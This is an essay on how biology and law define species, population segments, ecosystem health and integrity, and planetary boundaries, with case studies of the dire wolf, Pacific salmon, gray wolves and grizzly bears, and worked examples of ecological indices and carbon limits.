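In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large North American predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had read dire wolf DNA from a tooth and a skull and made 20 edits to 14 genes in gray wolf cells. They then cloned the cells and placed the embryos in domestic dogs, which gave birth to three white pups.

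Colossal estimated that dire wolves and gray wolves share 99.5 per cent of their DNA. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so even on that estimate about 12 million would differ. The company defended calling its pups dire wolves by citing a definition of species based on appearance. Canid specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor suitable substitutes for them. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later described them as gray wolves with 20 edits.

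The pups are not dire wolves under any definition based on ancestry, because their parents and grandparents were gray wolves. They are not dire wolves under the ecological concept either, since they live in a fenced reserve and have never hunted Ice Age bison as dire wolves did. An animal with a complete dire wolf genome would be harder to classify. Kitcher's view of species as sets could include it. Hull had earlier considered a similar case and concluded that a newly evolved species identical to an extinct pterodactyl, except in origin, would be a different species.

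In 2020 scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from the frozen cells of an animal that died in 1988, and a later clone from the same cells gave birth in 2024. The chain of cell divisions never broke, so even Hull could accept the offspring as part of the old lineage. They also carry genes that other living ferrets had lost.

Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, welcomed the dire wolf announcement and suggested that "de-extinction" could become a foundation of conservation. If a species is a lineage, gene-edited wolves cannot replace one that people let die out, though gene editing might still help surviving populations.

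### Populations in American law

The U.S. Department of the Interior administers most of the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act classes a species as endangered if it is in danger of extinction in all or a significant portion of its range, and as threatened if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. Biologists had not agreed on what a species is, so Congress wrote its own definition. Since 1978 that definition has included subspecies and, for vertebrates, any "distinct population segment" that interbreeds when mature. The government can therefore protect the bears of one region without protecting all bears, but it cannot list only the monarch butterflies that winter in California, because butterflies are invertebrates.

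Congress left "distinct" undefined. For Pacific salmon, Robin Waples, a geneticist at the National Marine Fisheries Service, supplied a definition in 1991. He proposed that a population counts if it is an evolutionarily significant unit, which requires that it

- be substantially isolated in reproduction from other populations of the species, and
- represent an important component of the species' evolutionary legacy.

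Isolation must be strong enough for important differences to build up, but it need not be complete. The legacy requirement concerns the future as well as the past, because the differences a population has accumulated can help the species adapt later.

In 1996 the Fisheries Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a joint policy for vertebrates generally. Officials first decide whether a population is discrete. It must be markedly separate from others because of physical, physiological, ecological or behavioural factors, or an international border must divide it from populations that another country manages differently. Officials then decide whether the population is significant, based on evidence such as an unusual habitat, a large gap that its loss would leave in the range, marked genetic differences, or its being the only natural population left. Finally, they decide its status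 by asking whether it would be endangered or threatened if it were a species.

The policy's border provision departs far from natural boundaries, since a lynx does not change when it walks from Canada into Maine. But the provision makes sense in a law whose reach stops at the border, and the requirement of significance limits its effect.

### Salmon and their hatcheries

Most Pacific salmon return to breed in the stream where they hatched, so populations that mix in the ocean rarely interbreed. The sockeye of Redfish Lake in Idaho swim about 900 miles from the sea and climb about 6,500 feet. They meet the isolation requirement because other sockeye breed far away, and no other sockeye makes such a journey, which supports the legacy requirement. The Fisheries Service listed them as endangered in 1991, when only four adults returned.

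Pink salmon populations that fit Waples's criteria can share a river and be separated only by time. The fish breed at exactly two years of age and then die, so those that spawn in odd years never breed with those that spawn in even years. The agency treats the two groups as separate units, with a clear boundary that can't be drawn on a map.

Hatchery fish were the most difficult case. In 1998 the agency placed the coho salmon of the Oregon coast in one evolutionarily significant unit that included some hatchery fish. It then listed only the naturally spawned fish, so two genetically alike coho could live in the same stream with only one of them protected. In *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans* (2001), federal judge Michael Hogan struck down the listing. He reasoned that the Act permits the agency to list a species, a subspecies or a distinct population segment, but nothing smaller.

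This reading of the statute is persuasive, but it left open how to count hatchery fish. Suppose a unit contains 10,000 hatchery coho and 2,000 wild ones. If both count equally, the unit looks safe, though it might collapse if the hatcheries closed. In 2005 the agency decided to include hatchery fish that had not diverged far from the wild population, but to judge the unit's extinction risk mainly by how well its natural populations could sustain themselves. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn* (2009). The compromise resembles the test of maintenance, since a unit that needs people to hatch its young is not maintaining itself.

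### Redrawing the gray wolf

By the time the gray wolf received federal protection, it had disappeared from nearly all of the United States outside Alaska. The Fish and Wildlife Service has since redrawn the wolf's legal units several times, and courts have rejected most of the changes.

| Rule | Unit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The 48 contiguous states, with Minnesota separate | The agency listed wolves as threatened in Minnesota and endangered elsewhere |
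| 2003 | Eastern, western and southwestern segments | The agency reduced protection in the east and west; two courts reversed this in 2005 |
| 2007 | Western Great Lakes | The agency delisted this segment; a court reversed it in 2008 |
| 2009 | Northern Rocky Mountains except Wyoming | The agency delisted these wolves; a court reversed it in 2010 and Congress restored it in 2011 |
| 2011 | Western Great Lakes | The agency delisted the segment again; a court reversed it in 2014 |
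| 2020 | All gray wolves still listed, apart from Mexican wolves | The agency delisted them; a court reversed it in 2022 |

In the 2010 case, Judge Donald Molloy applied the same principle as Hogan. The Northern Rockies population was one segment, so the agency could not delist its wolves in Montana and Idaho while protecting those in Wyoming. Congress overrode him by statute but did not change the principle. In 2017 an appeals court agreed that the second Great Lakes rule was unlawful, but for a different reason. It held that the agency may separate a recovered segment from a wider listing only after considering the effect on the wolves left outside it. Otherwise the agency could delist the healthy part and leave a remainder too scattered to qualify for protection.

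An animal's legal protection can depend more on the boundaries of population segments than on anything about the animal. The Northern Rockies wolf segment includes the eastern third of Oregon but not the rest of the state. In 2011 a young male wolf known as OR-7 left a pack in northeastern Oregon and walked to California. When he left the segment, he became an endangered wolf under federal law.

The Center for Biological Diversity sued in early 2026 to force the federal wildlife agency to write a national recovery plan for gray wolves, Knappenberger reports in *Feds face lawsuit over reversal on wolf recovery plan*. The existing plans cover particular regions. The Center points out that gray wolves occupy less than 15 per cent of their historical range in the United States, while the agency maintains that they would not benefit from a national plan.

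Pressure to delist has also grown. Industry groups and nonprofits filed a petition for delisting on 21 August (Cheuk 2026, *Property rights group petitions FWS to strip protections for gray wolves*). Two weeks later, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave Burgum 90 days to determine whether gray and Mexican wolves had met their recovery criteria, and told him to begin delisting them if they had (The Straits Times, *Trump again seeks to remove protections for wolves*). The order did not itself remove any protection. It also asked Burgum to draft a recommendation for legislation (Idaho State Journal, *Trump gives feds 90 days to consider removing endangered species protections*).

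Whether "the gray wolf" has met the criteria depends on which wolves the term refers to. According to KBIA's *Trump plan would allow ranchers to kill wolves* (2026), the Great Lakes requirement is a combined population of 100 in Michigan and Wisconsin and a stable or growing population in Minnesota. Michigan has more than 750 wolves. Wisconsin has about 1,162, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Wolf Protections on the Clock. What Would Change in Wisconsin?* (2026), an opinion article that favours more state control. Together, the two states have about nineteen times the required number. These counts are little evidence about Colorado or California, where wolves are few and absent from most areas.

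Congress is considering both a national and a regional unit for delisting gray wolves. PJ Media reports that the House passed a bill to reissue the 2020 rule, which would delist them across the country. Two Democratic senators proposed a narrower bill that covers Wisconsin, Minnesota and Michigan's Upper Peninsula and would require an updated monitoring plan before delisting. In late November, both bills were before a Senate committee, and Burgum's deadline was 3 December 2026.

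Moving the wolf from endangered to threatened would now have larger effects than it once did. For decades, most threatened animals automatically received nearly the same protection as endangered ones. According to the National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026), the Fish and Wildlife Service ended this for species it lists or reclassifies as threatened after 20 August 2026. Each now gets only the protections in a rule written for it, and the agency doesn't have to issue that rule when it lists or reclassifies the species. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. cancels protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026) reports that about 30 species, including the monarch butterfly, were then awaiting a decision on threatened status. Supporters of the change argue that lighter rules for threatened species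 reward landowners who help a species recover.

### Grizzly bears between listing and delisting

The government has listed the grizzly bear as threatened in the 48 contiguous states since 1975. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Proposes Rule to Allow More Killing of Grizzly Bears* (2026) reports that just over 2,000 bears survive there, in four isolated areas that make up 6 per cent of their former range. The Fish and Wildlife Service delisted the Yellowstone population in 2007 and again in 2017, and courts restored protection both times. In the later case, the judges faulted the agency for neglecting the bears outside Yellowstone and the Yellowstone population's need for new genes. Under Wright's formula, even one successful migrant per generation would make a considerable genetic difference. Utah Public Radio's *Here's why conservationists are worried about a delayed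 plan for grizzly bears* (2026) reports that states have trucked bears from one area to another to bring in new genes.

In its last days, the Biden administration proposed to keep the bears listed but give landowners more freedom to kill those that threaten livestock. A federal judge later extended the deadline for a final rule to 18 December 2026. The rule must revise or remove the listing for the 48 states.

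Meanwhile, the Trump administration proposed a different route in July, under which grizzlies would stay on the list while western states managed them (Stevenson, 2026, *Trump admin proposes to hand states control over grizzlies*). *GYE grizzly deaths prompt more concern about ESA changes* (Lundquist, 2026) describes two tiers. Where bears are doing badly, trappers could still set wolf traps that might injure a grizzly by accident. Where they are doing well, as around Yellowstone, people could kill them in any way that federal law, state law and agreements with the states allow. The agency would review the tiers every year. A senior official called the proposal a "safety net" in case delisting fails (Dawson, 2026, *The Trump administration has a 'safety net'*), and six conservation groups called it a backdoor delisting.

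The two sides disagree about which deaths matter. At least 81 grizzlies had died in the Yellowstone region in 2026 with two months of the year left, more than in any previous year. A Wyoming wildlife official saw no cause for alarm, because state agencies had killed only one female inside the central zone where biologists monitor the population. Females largely determine how fast a bear population grows, so their deaths in that zone are a sensible measure of whether the population will survive. A male killed on a ranch outside the zone loses as much as a female killed inside it, but his death hardly affects the assessment.

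### Killing an animal and endangering a species

The Endangered Species Act protects individual animals and species through separate provisions. Section 9 forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal, which includes killing, trapping or harming it. Section 7 requires federal agencies to ensure that the actions they carry out, fund or authorize are not likely to jeopardize a listed species or destroy its critical habitat.

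For decades, the government's definition of "harm" under the Endangered Species Act included serious damage to habitat if it actually killed or injured wildlife, for example by preventing animals from breeding or feeding. The Supreme Court upheld this definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995). Mondaq's *Recent Endangered Species Act Rule Deletes Regulatory Definitions Of "Harm"* reports that the government withdrew it, effective 14 September 2026. An internal Fish and Wildlife Service memo now limits "take" to deliberate acts aimed at a particular animal. Twenty-one state attorneys general have sued.

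The narrow reading has much the same defect as a rule that protects only membranes, because it covers shooting a wolf but not felling the woods where an owl would have nested. Section 7 still covers habitat, but only where a federal agency is involved, so a landowner who clears those woods with his own money and needs no federal permit may now break neither rule.

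## Ecosystem health, integrity and harm

Biologists can recognize a torn membrane as damage to a cell without asking what anyone wants from the cell. They have no equally simple sign of damage to an ecosystem. Fire can kill almost every tree in a stand of jack pine, but the stand usually grows back because heat opens the cones and releases the seeds. A farmer who drains a marsh and sows wheat also kills most of the plants, but nobody considers the new wheat a recovery of the marsh. To explain the difference, ecologists have to specify what condition an ecosystem ought to be in, or at least which changes it can undergo and still be the same ecosystem.

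### Health, integrity, stability and resilience

An ecosystem is stable to the extent that it stays in much the same state over time. Ecologists define resilience, its response to disturbance, in two ways. *What is a healthy ecosystem?* (Costanza and Mageau, 1999) attributes one definition to Stuart Pimm, who measured how long a system takes to recover, and the other to C. S. Holling, who measured how much stress a system can absorb and still return to its former state. Neither definition implies that the state is a good one. A lake full of algae can stay that way for decades after farmers stop polluting it, because phosphorus in the mud keeps feeding the algae. The lake is then highly resilient in Holling's sense, which makes it hard to clean up.

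Health and integrity are both terms of approval, but the American ecologist James Karr distinguishes them in *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same* (1996). A place has integrity if it matches its original condition, still supporting the full range of species and processes expected in the region's natural habitat. Health means flourishing, which is also possible on land that people farm, log or build on. Karr considers a use of land healthy if it doesn't reduce the site's future usefulness or degrade places beyond it. A wheat field on a drained marsh could therefore be healthy if it keeps its soil and leaks no fertilizer into the river, but it would have almost no integrity because the marsh was destroyed to create it.

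### Karr's index of biotic integrity

The US Clean Water Act aims to restore the biological integrity of the nation's waters, but agencies long relied on chemical tests, which cannot detect a straightened channel or an altered flow. In *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* (1981), Karr proposed examining the fish instead. *Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters* (Karr, Fausch and colleagues, 1986) describes a version of his index in which a biologist takes twelve measures of the fish in a stretch of stream and compares them with the values expected in a similar stream that people have hardly disturbed.

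A measure scores 5 if it is close to the expected value, 3 if it differs somewhat and 1 if it differs strongly. For example, a stream scores 5 on the omnivore measure if omnivores make up less than 20 per cent of its fish, and 1 if they make up more than 45 per cent. Omnivores tend to take over when the insects and other prey that specialists need become scarce. The twelve scores add up to between 12 and 60.

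Two imaginary streams show how the total works:

| Measure | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fish species | 3 | 3 |
| Darter species | 3 | 1 |
| Sunfish species | 3 | 1 |
| Sucker species | 3 | 1 |
| Species that tolerate little disturbance | 3 | 1 |
| Share of green sunfish, a hardy species | 5 | 5 |
| Share of omnivores | 1 | 5 |
| Share of insect-eating minnows | 1 | 5 |
| Share of top predators | 5 | 5 |
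| Number of fish | 5 | 5 |
| Share of hybrids | 5 | 5 |
| Share of diseased or deformed fish | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **42** | **42** |

Both streams count as "fair", but they have different problems. Stream A has fish from every expected group, but its food web has shifted towards omnivores. Stream B has a normal food web but has lost most of its darters and suckers, which feed mainly on the stream bed. Karr and colleagues report that sewage effluent reduced the number of fish and altered the food web, whereas habitat changes affected darters most. A manager might therefore look for pollution upstream of A and for silt or dredging in B.

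Karr's data include a similar pair of sites, which both scored 44. A small stream beside a wood in Indiana farmland had few omnivores, but no top predators or sensitive species. A site on the Fox River in Illinois had both top predators and sensitive species, but scored 3 on half of the measures. Karr admitted that he had chosen the values 1, 3 and 5 arbitrarily, and he advised people to use the total only alongside the separate scores. The separate scores can mislead too, because a more degraded stream in the same part of Indiana got full marks for having no green sunfish, although it had no sunfish of any kind.

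### Vigour, organization and resilience

Karr's method requires some idea of which species ought to be present. The ecological economist Robert Costanza wanted a measure that would apply to any complex system, including an economy. In 1992 he proposed multiplying three quantities:

$$HI = V \times O \times R$$

*HI* is the health index. *V* is vigour, the system's level of activity, such as the rate at which its plants produce organic matter. *O* is organization, or how diverse the system's parts and the connections between them are. *R* is resilience. *O* and *R* each range from 0 to 1.

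Because the formula multiplies vigour, organization and resilience, a system that lacks any one of them has no health. In Costanza and Mageau's examples, ice and rock have no vigour, a lake overloaded with nutrients has vigour but little organization, and a plantation has so little resilience that they call it "brittle". However, a high value can compensate for a low one if none is zero. Vigour has no upper limit in the formula, so fertilizer that doubled a lake's vigour would exactly offset the loss of half its organization.

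To measure organization, Costanza and Mageau use average mutual information, which Robert Ulanowicz had applied to food webs:

$$AMI = \sum_{i,j} \frac{T_{ij}}{T}\,\log_2\frac{T_{ij}\,T}{T_{i\cdot}\,T_{\cdot j}}$$

Here *T*<sub>ij</sub> is the flow of material from part *i* to part *j*, *T*<sub>i·</sub> is all flow out of *i*, *T*<sub>·j</sub> is all flow into *j*, and *T* is the total flow. Suppose two kinds of fish eat two kinds of insect, and each kind of insect and each kind of fish accounts for half the flow. If each kind of fish eats a different kind of insect, the measure equals 1 bit, because the kind of insect determines which fish eats it. If both kinds of fish eat both kinds of insect equally, the measure equals zero, although the species and the total flow are the same.

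The specialists' food web is more organized but less resilient. If one insect disappears, the fish that depends on it starves, whereas a generalist can switch to the other insect. Costanza and Mageau therefore suggest estimating resilience from the number of alternative routes through the food web, which they measure as *H* − *AMI*, where *H* is the total uncertainty about the flows. This gives 0 bits for the specialists and 2 bits for the generalists. Multiplying organization by resilience gives zero for both food webs. If each fish instead gets 80 per cent of its food from one insect and 20 per cent from the other, organization is about 0.28, resilience is about 1.44, and their product is about 0.40.

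That fits Costanza and Mageau's view that a healthy ecosystem balances organization against resilience. They expect the right balance to vary, with estuaries needing more resilience than the open ocean because their conditions change more. They compared six estuaries and rated the relatively unspoiled Kromme healthier than the polluted Swartkops. That ranking is plausible, but they had no independent measure of health to check it against.

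### When an ecosystem collapses

The International Union for Conservation of Nature adopted criteria for a Red List of Ecosystems in 2014. Under these criteria an ecosystem has collapsed when it has lost its defining features and a different kind of ecosystem has replaced it. Assessors place the Aral Sea in this category, although parts of its basin still hold water. To estimate how close other ecosystems are to collapse, they examine

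- how fast the ecosystem's area is shrinking,
- whether that area is small and under threat,
- how far its physical surroundings have degraded,
- how far the interactions among its species have broken down, and
- how likely it is to collapse according to a quantitative model.

An ecosystem is Critically Endangered if, for example, it has lost at least 80 per cent of its area in 50 years, or if its modelled chance of collapse within 50 years is at least 50 per cent. The worst result on any criterion determines the category, so good results on the others cannot offset it as they could in a sum.

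To measure degradation, assessors calculate how far the ecosystem has moved from its earlier state towards the point of collapse. Suppose a lake was 20 metres deep fifty years ago and is now 11 metres deep, and assessors think its characteristic fish would die out at 8 metres. It has gone (20 − 11)/(20 − 8), or 75 per cent, of the way to collapse, which makes it Endangered. The 8-metre estimate is uncertain, and raising it by just one metre increases the figure to 82 per cent and makes the lake Critically Endangered.

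### Measuring integrity from space

Few ecosystems have records as good as those of Karr's streams, so several groups use satellite data instead. The Forest Landscape Integrity Index, which Hedley Grantham and colleagues published in 2020, scores forests from 0 to 10. It subtracts points for visible disturbances such as roads, farms and tree loss, for the effects these probably have nearby, and for lost connections between forests. By this measure, about 40 per cent of the world's remaining forest has high integrity. Satellites cannot count animals under a canopy, so the index estimates the effects of hunting from how close a forest is to human activity. In 2022 Samantha Hill and colleagues proposed an Ecosystem Integrity Index for all land, which scores structure, composition and function from 0 to 1 against a natural baseline.

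Estimates of how much land is intact depend heavily on the definition. A forest that has lost its elephants but kept its trees can be intact under some definitions but not others. Andrew Plumptre and colleagues also considered whether places still had the animals that lived there in 1500, and concluded in 2021 that only 2.8 per cent of the Earth's land could qualify as outstanding examples of ecological integrity. Critics disputed their definition and methods. *Response* (2022), a reply, accepts that choosing sites for conservation will require a broader interpretation of intactness.

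### Objections to a single score

In 1993 Glenn Suter, who later became a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, criticized these indices because a total can hide a serious failure in one part, as it does in streams A and B. A manager or an AI system that had to keep a stream's total at 42 could let the darters die out if a decline in omnivores made up for the lost points. Suter also thought "health" makes sense for organisms but not for ecosystems. Soderlund, who interviewed Suter for *Don't Take Your Ecosystem to a Doctor* (2013), concludes that the metaphor helps scientists talk to the public but does not give them measurable goals.

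Karr and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. Their method keeps the separate scores, so a biologist can use them to find out what went wrong. *Biological Monitoring*, which defends such methods, traces some of the distrust of indices to older measures of species diversity, which could rise as a stream got worse. For example, if one species makes up 91 per cent of the fish and nine others 1 per cent each, the Shannon index, a common measure of diversity, is 0.50. If seven species disappear and the other three become equally common, it rises to 1.10. An index that also records which species are present is less likely to mislead in this way.

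Suter's point about organisms is weaker against Costanza's definition, which also applies to economies. In *Ecosystem Health* (1995), David Rapport defends the idea of ecosystem health without treating ecosystems as organisms. But a definition that fits economies, lakes and cells does not explain why anyone should want a particular lake to be healthy. There are also practical problems. *Assemblage-based biomonitoring of freshwater ecosystem health via multimetric indices* discusses eleven concerns about indices like Karr's and notes that their developers have not always used rigorous study designs.

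Robert Lackey, an American fisheries scientist, argued in 2001 that choosing a reference state is a value judgment, which scientists should not present as a finding. A biologist can discover that a stream has no darters, but whether it ought to have them depends on people's values. *Ecological health indicators* similarly distinguishes measuring a place's condition from judging it healthy, which depends on a society's values and goals. Davis (2024) adds that people must also decide what makes something the same ecosystem over time. If a marsh is drained and turned into a wheat field, for example, that decision determines whether the marsh is in poor condition or no longer exists.

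Karr and colleagues reply that every standard of water quality involves judgment, including the limits on toxic chemicals. That is true, but those limits usually serve a goal people already share, such as not being poisoned. Fewer people agree that a stream should resemble what it was before farming. Once people choose that earlier state as the reference, though, how far the stream departs from it is largely a factual question.

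### Whether ecosystems have integrity at all

In *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable* (2021), Yasha Rohwer and Emma Marris argue that ecosystems change too much in space and time to have any wholeness to lose. They think forests and reefs only look whole because human lives and historical records are short. In their view, people who praise integrity usually care about diversity, complexity and cultural ties to beloved places, and should name those values instead.

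*Ecological integrity is both real and valuable*, a reply by Karr, Larson and Chu (2022), supports its claim with the recovery of the Scioto River in Ohio. The river recovered so well between 1979 and 2017 that as many as 70 fish species could again live near Columbus, including some that had been absent for more than a century. In *The concept of ecological integrity may have been useful*, Marris and Rohwer (2022) answer that the concept's usefulness does not prove that integrity exists or has moral value. The Scioto case shows that monitoring based on integrity can guide successful restoration. But the river also gained diversity, so Marris and Rohwer can welcome its recovery without appealing to integrity.

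A better test is a case where the two values conflict. Karr and colleagues note that western American streams naturally have few species, so an increase in the number often means people have introduced fish from elsewhere. Someone who cares only about the number of species could welcome the new fish, but someone who cares about integrity would want them gone. So integrity adds to diversity a faithfulness to a place's history. Rohwer and Marris would probably call this a cultural attachment. In *A Defense of Integrity*, Scoville thinks the concept is still distinctive and important, especially for wilder places, though he does not think it can set all the goals of environmentalism.

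According to *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems*, the philosopher J. Baird Callicott answers the argument from change by pointing out that human communities, like ecosystems, change over time. London in 1600 and London today have no residents in common, but the city has had better and worse times. The comparison shows that change alone does not rule out damage. However, much of what makes a time bad for London is bad for Londoners, who undoubtedly have interests.

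### Whether an ecosystem has a good of its own

If an ecosystem had interests of its own, people could harm it even when they harmed nobody else. The most developed basis for the view that ecosystems have interests is organizational closure, the loop by which a cell makes the parts that channel its own processes. Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani apply this idea to ecosystems in *Function in ecology* (2014), treating living things as constraints on the flow of matter and energy. For example, plants turn carbon dioxide and nutrients into leaves, and fungi and bacteria break down dead leaves into nutrients that plants can use again. Each group depends on the other, and its function is its contribution to this mutual dependence.

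This account defines malfunction without reference to human wishes. If a pollutant killed the decomposers in a forest, dead leaves would pile up, the trees would run short of nutrients, and the forest would be failing by the standard of its own organization. jdrakephd argues in *Can Ecosystems Malfunction?* that ecosystems have no such standard. Ecosystems do not reproduce, and natural selection does not shape them as units, so on this view a wetland malfunctions only if people have given it a purpose, such as filtering water.

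Harley Cahen made a related argument in *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems* (1988). He granted that a thing without feelings can have interests if it has goals. A tree bends towards the light because this has helped trees survive, so reaching the light is a goal of the tree. A forest's recovery from a fire is a by-product of seedlings growing in ways that serve their own survival and reproduction, even if it seems to be a goal of the ecosystem.

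Cahen's argument would fail if selection acted on whole ecosystems. In 2000 William Swenson and colleagues produced such selection in a laboratory by growing plants in pots of soil and repeatedly using soil from the pots with the largest plants to start the next set. Over generations, the soil communities came to affect plant growth differently. The experiment shows that ecosystem-level selection is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common, because wild forests have no breeder and no clear offspring.

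Defenders of the organizational account can reject Cahen's demand for a history of selection, since they care about how the parts depend on one another now. But the parts of an ecosystem depend on it less than the parts of a cell do on the cell. An enzyme outside its cell soon breaks down and nothing replaces it, whereas many beetles can fly to another wood and breed there. The organizational account is more convincing as a reason to think that decomposers have a function in the forest than as a reason to think that the forest has a goal.

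Even if closure were enough to give an ecosystem interests, it would not always determine which state of the ecosystem to protect. Algae and bacteria recycle nutrients in a green, polluted lake, just as they do in a clear one. Costanza and Mageau treat such pollution as cutting short the life of the clear-water system and starting that of another. If each system had a good of its own, cleaning up the lake would harm the green system just as the pollution had harmed the clear one. People who speak for the lake would have to choose between the two systems, and closure would not be a reason to prefer the clear one.

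Philosophers who tie interests to sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, avoid this problem. For them, polluting the lake is wrong because it harms people and other sentient animals. They can object to almost any serious damage, since ecosystems usually contain such animals, but they cannot count the loss of the ecosystem as a further harm. They may also object to some restoration. Fishery managers sometimes poison introduced fish so that native species can return. The restored ecosystem may score well on Karr's index, but if fish can feel pain, the benefits to other sentient creatures would have to be large enough to justify killing the fish.

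## Planetary boundaries as limits on pressure

People who disagree about what condition a lake or forest should be in may still agree to limit the fertilizer that runs into it or the carbon dioxide in the air above it. In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed such limits for the whole planet. They started from the Holocene, the past 11,700 years of fairly steady climate in which people began to farm and build cities, and asked how much people could disturb the Earth without ending those conditions. They called the limits planetary boundaries and the range within them a "safe operating space" for humanity.

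### Nine processes and their limits

The framework covers nine processes: climate change, change in biosphere integrity, land-system change (chiefly the clearing of forests), freshwater change, flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, ocean acidification, aerosols (fine particles in the air), ozone layer thinning, and "novel entities" such as plastics and synthetic chemicals. For each process, scientists choose one or two control variables, which are quantities that track how much people are disturbing it. They estimate the range over which the risk of serious change rises and set the limit at the cautious end. For carbon dioxide, the range is 350 to 450 parts per million, so the limit is 350.

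The 2023 values below for climate and biosphere integrity come from an update by Katherine Richardson and colleagues. The 2026 values come from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), a visual guide to the latest assessment.

| Control variable | Limit | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (ppm) | 350 | 417 | 426 |
| Extra heating from human activity (watts per square metre) | 1.0 | 2.91 | 3.1 |
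| Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | over 100 | 100 |
| Share of plant growth on land that people take or prevent | 10% | 30% | 21% |

The figures in the last row are probably not comparable, so the apparent increase in plant growth left to other species may not be real. Rogers (2026) explains in *Constraining the Technosphere* that the 2023 figure is a share of average plant growth over the Holocene, whereas older estimates used the growth that would occur without people. *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026), an account of the same 2026 assessment in the Swedish trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling, gives a figure of about a quarter.

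Richardson and colleagues found that people had exceeded six of the nine limits by 2023, and ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) still lists seven but reports record pressure on all of them. According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026), four are in the high-risk zone: climate, biosphere integrity, nitrogen and phosphorus, and novel entities. Only ozone and aerosols remain within their global limits, though aerosols exceed a regional limit in South Asia.

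### Why a cap is not a membrane

A planetary boundary is a point on a scale and, despite its name, has no inside or outside. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air without knowing where a forest ends, so the framework avoids the difficult task of defining the extent of forests and reefs. It also covers harms that a rule about membranes misses, such as warm water that starves a coral without tearing its tissue.

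A cap on a global total does not protect any particular ecosystem or species. The limit for land applies to the share of the world's original forest cover that remains, now 64 per cent. If that share were safely above the limit, a company could fell an ancient forest in one country without breaching it, provided enough forest remained elsewhere. Anyone who cares about that forest would still have to list it separately for protection or track its condition with a local index.

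A single needle can pierce a cell membrane, but it takes the combined emissions of many sources, such as car journeys and cement works, to push atmospheric carbon dioxide past the 350 ppm cap.

### Many small emitters

Suppose the atmosphere contains 349 ppm of carbon dioxide, just below the limit. One ppm weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, and land and sea absorb roughly half of what people emit, so it takes about 15.6 billion tonnes of emissions to raise the concentration by 1 ppm. If people then perform 20 billion separate acts that each emit one tonne, the concentration rises by about 1.28 ppm, to 350.28 ppm. For comparison, Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts fossil-fuel emissions in 2025 at 38.1 billion tonnes.

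Now take any one of those acts. If *c* is the starting concentration, *e* the rise from one act, *n* the number of acts and *L* the limit, the act makes the difference between staying within the limit and exceeding it only if

$$c + (n-1)e \;\le\; L \;<\; c + ne$$

With 20 billion acts of emission, the carbon dioxide concentration would exceed 350 ppm whether or not any one person had emitted a tonne. A rule that forbids only acts that change whether the limit is exceeded therefore forbids none of them, although together they exceed it.

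A rule that counted acts of emission in order and stopped them at the limit would give the whole allowance to whoever emitted first. It also could not be applied exactly, because an instrument accurate to a tenth of a ppm could not distinguish the act that crossed the limit from more than a billion others.

A small emission can still have an expected cost. Suppose that the climate has a dangerous threshold, that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 350 and 450 ppm, and that passing it would cause 100 trillion dollars of damage. One tonne raises the concentration by about 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ ppm, so its chance of passing the threshold is about 6.4 × 10⁻¹³. Multiplied by the damage, that gives an expected cost of 64 dollars. This reasoning gives people a reason to limit each emission, but it replaces the limit with a price, so someone who gains 100 dollars from emitting the tonne may go ahead.

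People who want to keep the total under a fixed cap have to divide it into shares. If 15.6 billion tonnes remained for 8 billion people, an equal share would be about two tonnes each. Before anyone could apply such a rule, they would have to settle

- whether the shares belong to people, companies or countries, and how much to keep for people not yet born,
- whether those with greater needs get more, and those with large past emissions less,
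- whether steel made in one country for buyers in another counts against the maker or the buyer,
- whether people may sell their shares, and
- whether everyone else must emit less when someone takes too much.

The total is uncertain too. Miljö & Utveckling reports that carbon uptake on land, excluding direct land-use change, has been roughly flat since about 2000, and that current models may overestimate future uptake. If 60 per cent of emissions stayed in the air instead of half, the total would fall from 15.6 billion tonnes to 13 billion, and everyone's share would fall with it.

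The actual atmosphere contains 426 ppm of carbon dioxide, which is already above the 350 ppm limit. The excess is about 590 billion tonnes, more than fifteen years of fossil-fuel emissions at the 2025 rate. A rule of shares based on this limit would give everyone zero and would then have to divide up the work of removing the excess.

Governments protected the ozone layer differently, by agreeing to phase out the chemicals that destroy it. A factory manager needs to know only whether a substance is on the list, not how much ozone remains over Antarctica. That approach suited a fairly small group of industrial chemicals that had substitutes. It would be harder to apply to nitrogen fertilizer, which many farmers cannot simply stop using.

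### The dispute over tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself and becomes hard to reverse. In 2018 the ecologists Montoya, Donohue and Pimm argued in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* that the framework wrongly treats tipping points as common. They cited reviews that found tipping points only rarely in natural systems. They also argued that people who manage land or fisheries cannot use the framework because it lacks clear definitions and units.

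Montoya and colleagues' best example is the extinction rate, which means little until someone chooses a period over which to average it. Suppose there are 10 million species and one dies out this year. Averaged over the year, the rate is 0.1 extinctions per million species per year, far below the limit of 10. Averaged over the day its last member died, the rate is 36.5, well above the limit. Averaging over decades avoids this problem, but Montoya and colleagues point out that Polynesian settlers in Hawaii wiped out so many species that even the global rate for those decades must have been exceptional. They see no reason why the loss of birds on remote islands should make ecosystems collapse all over the world.

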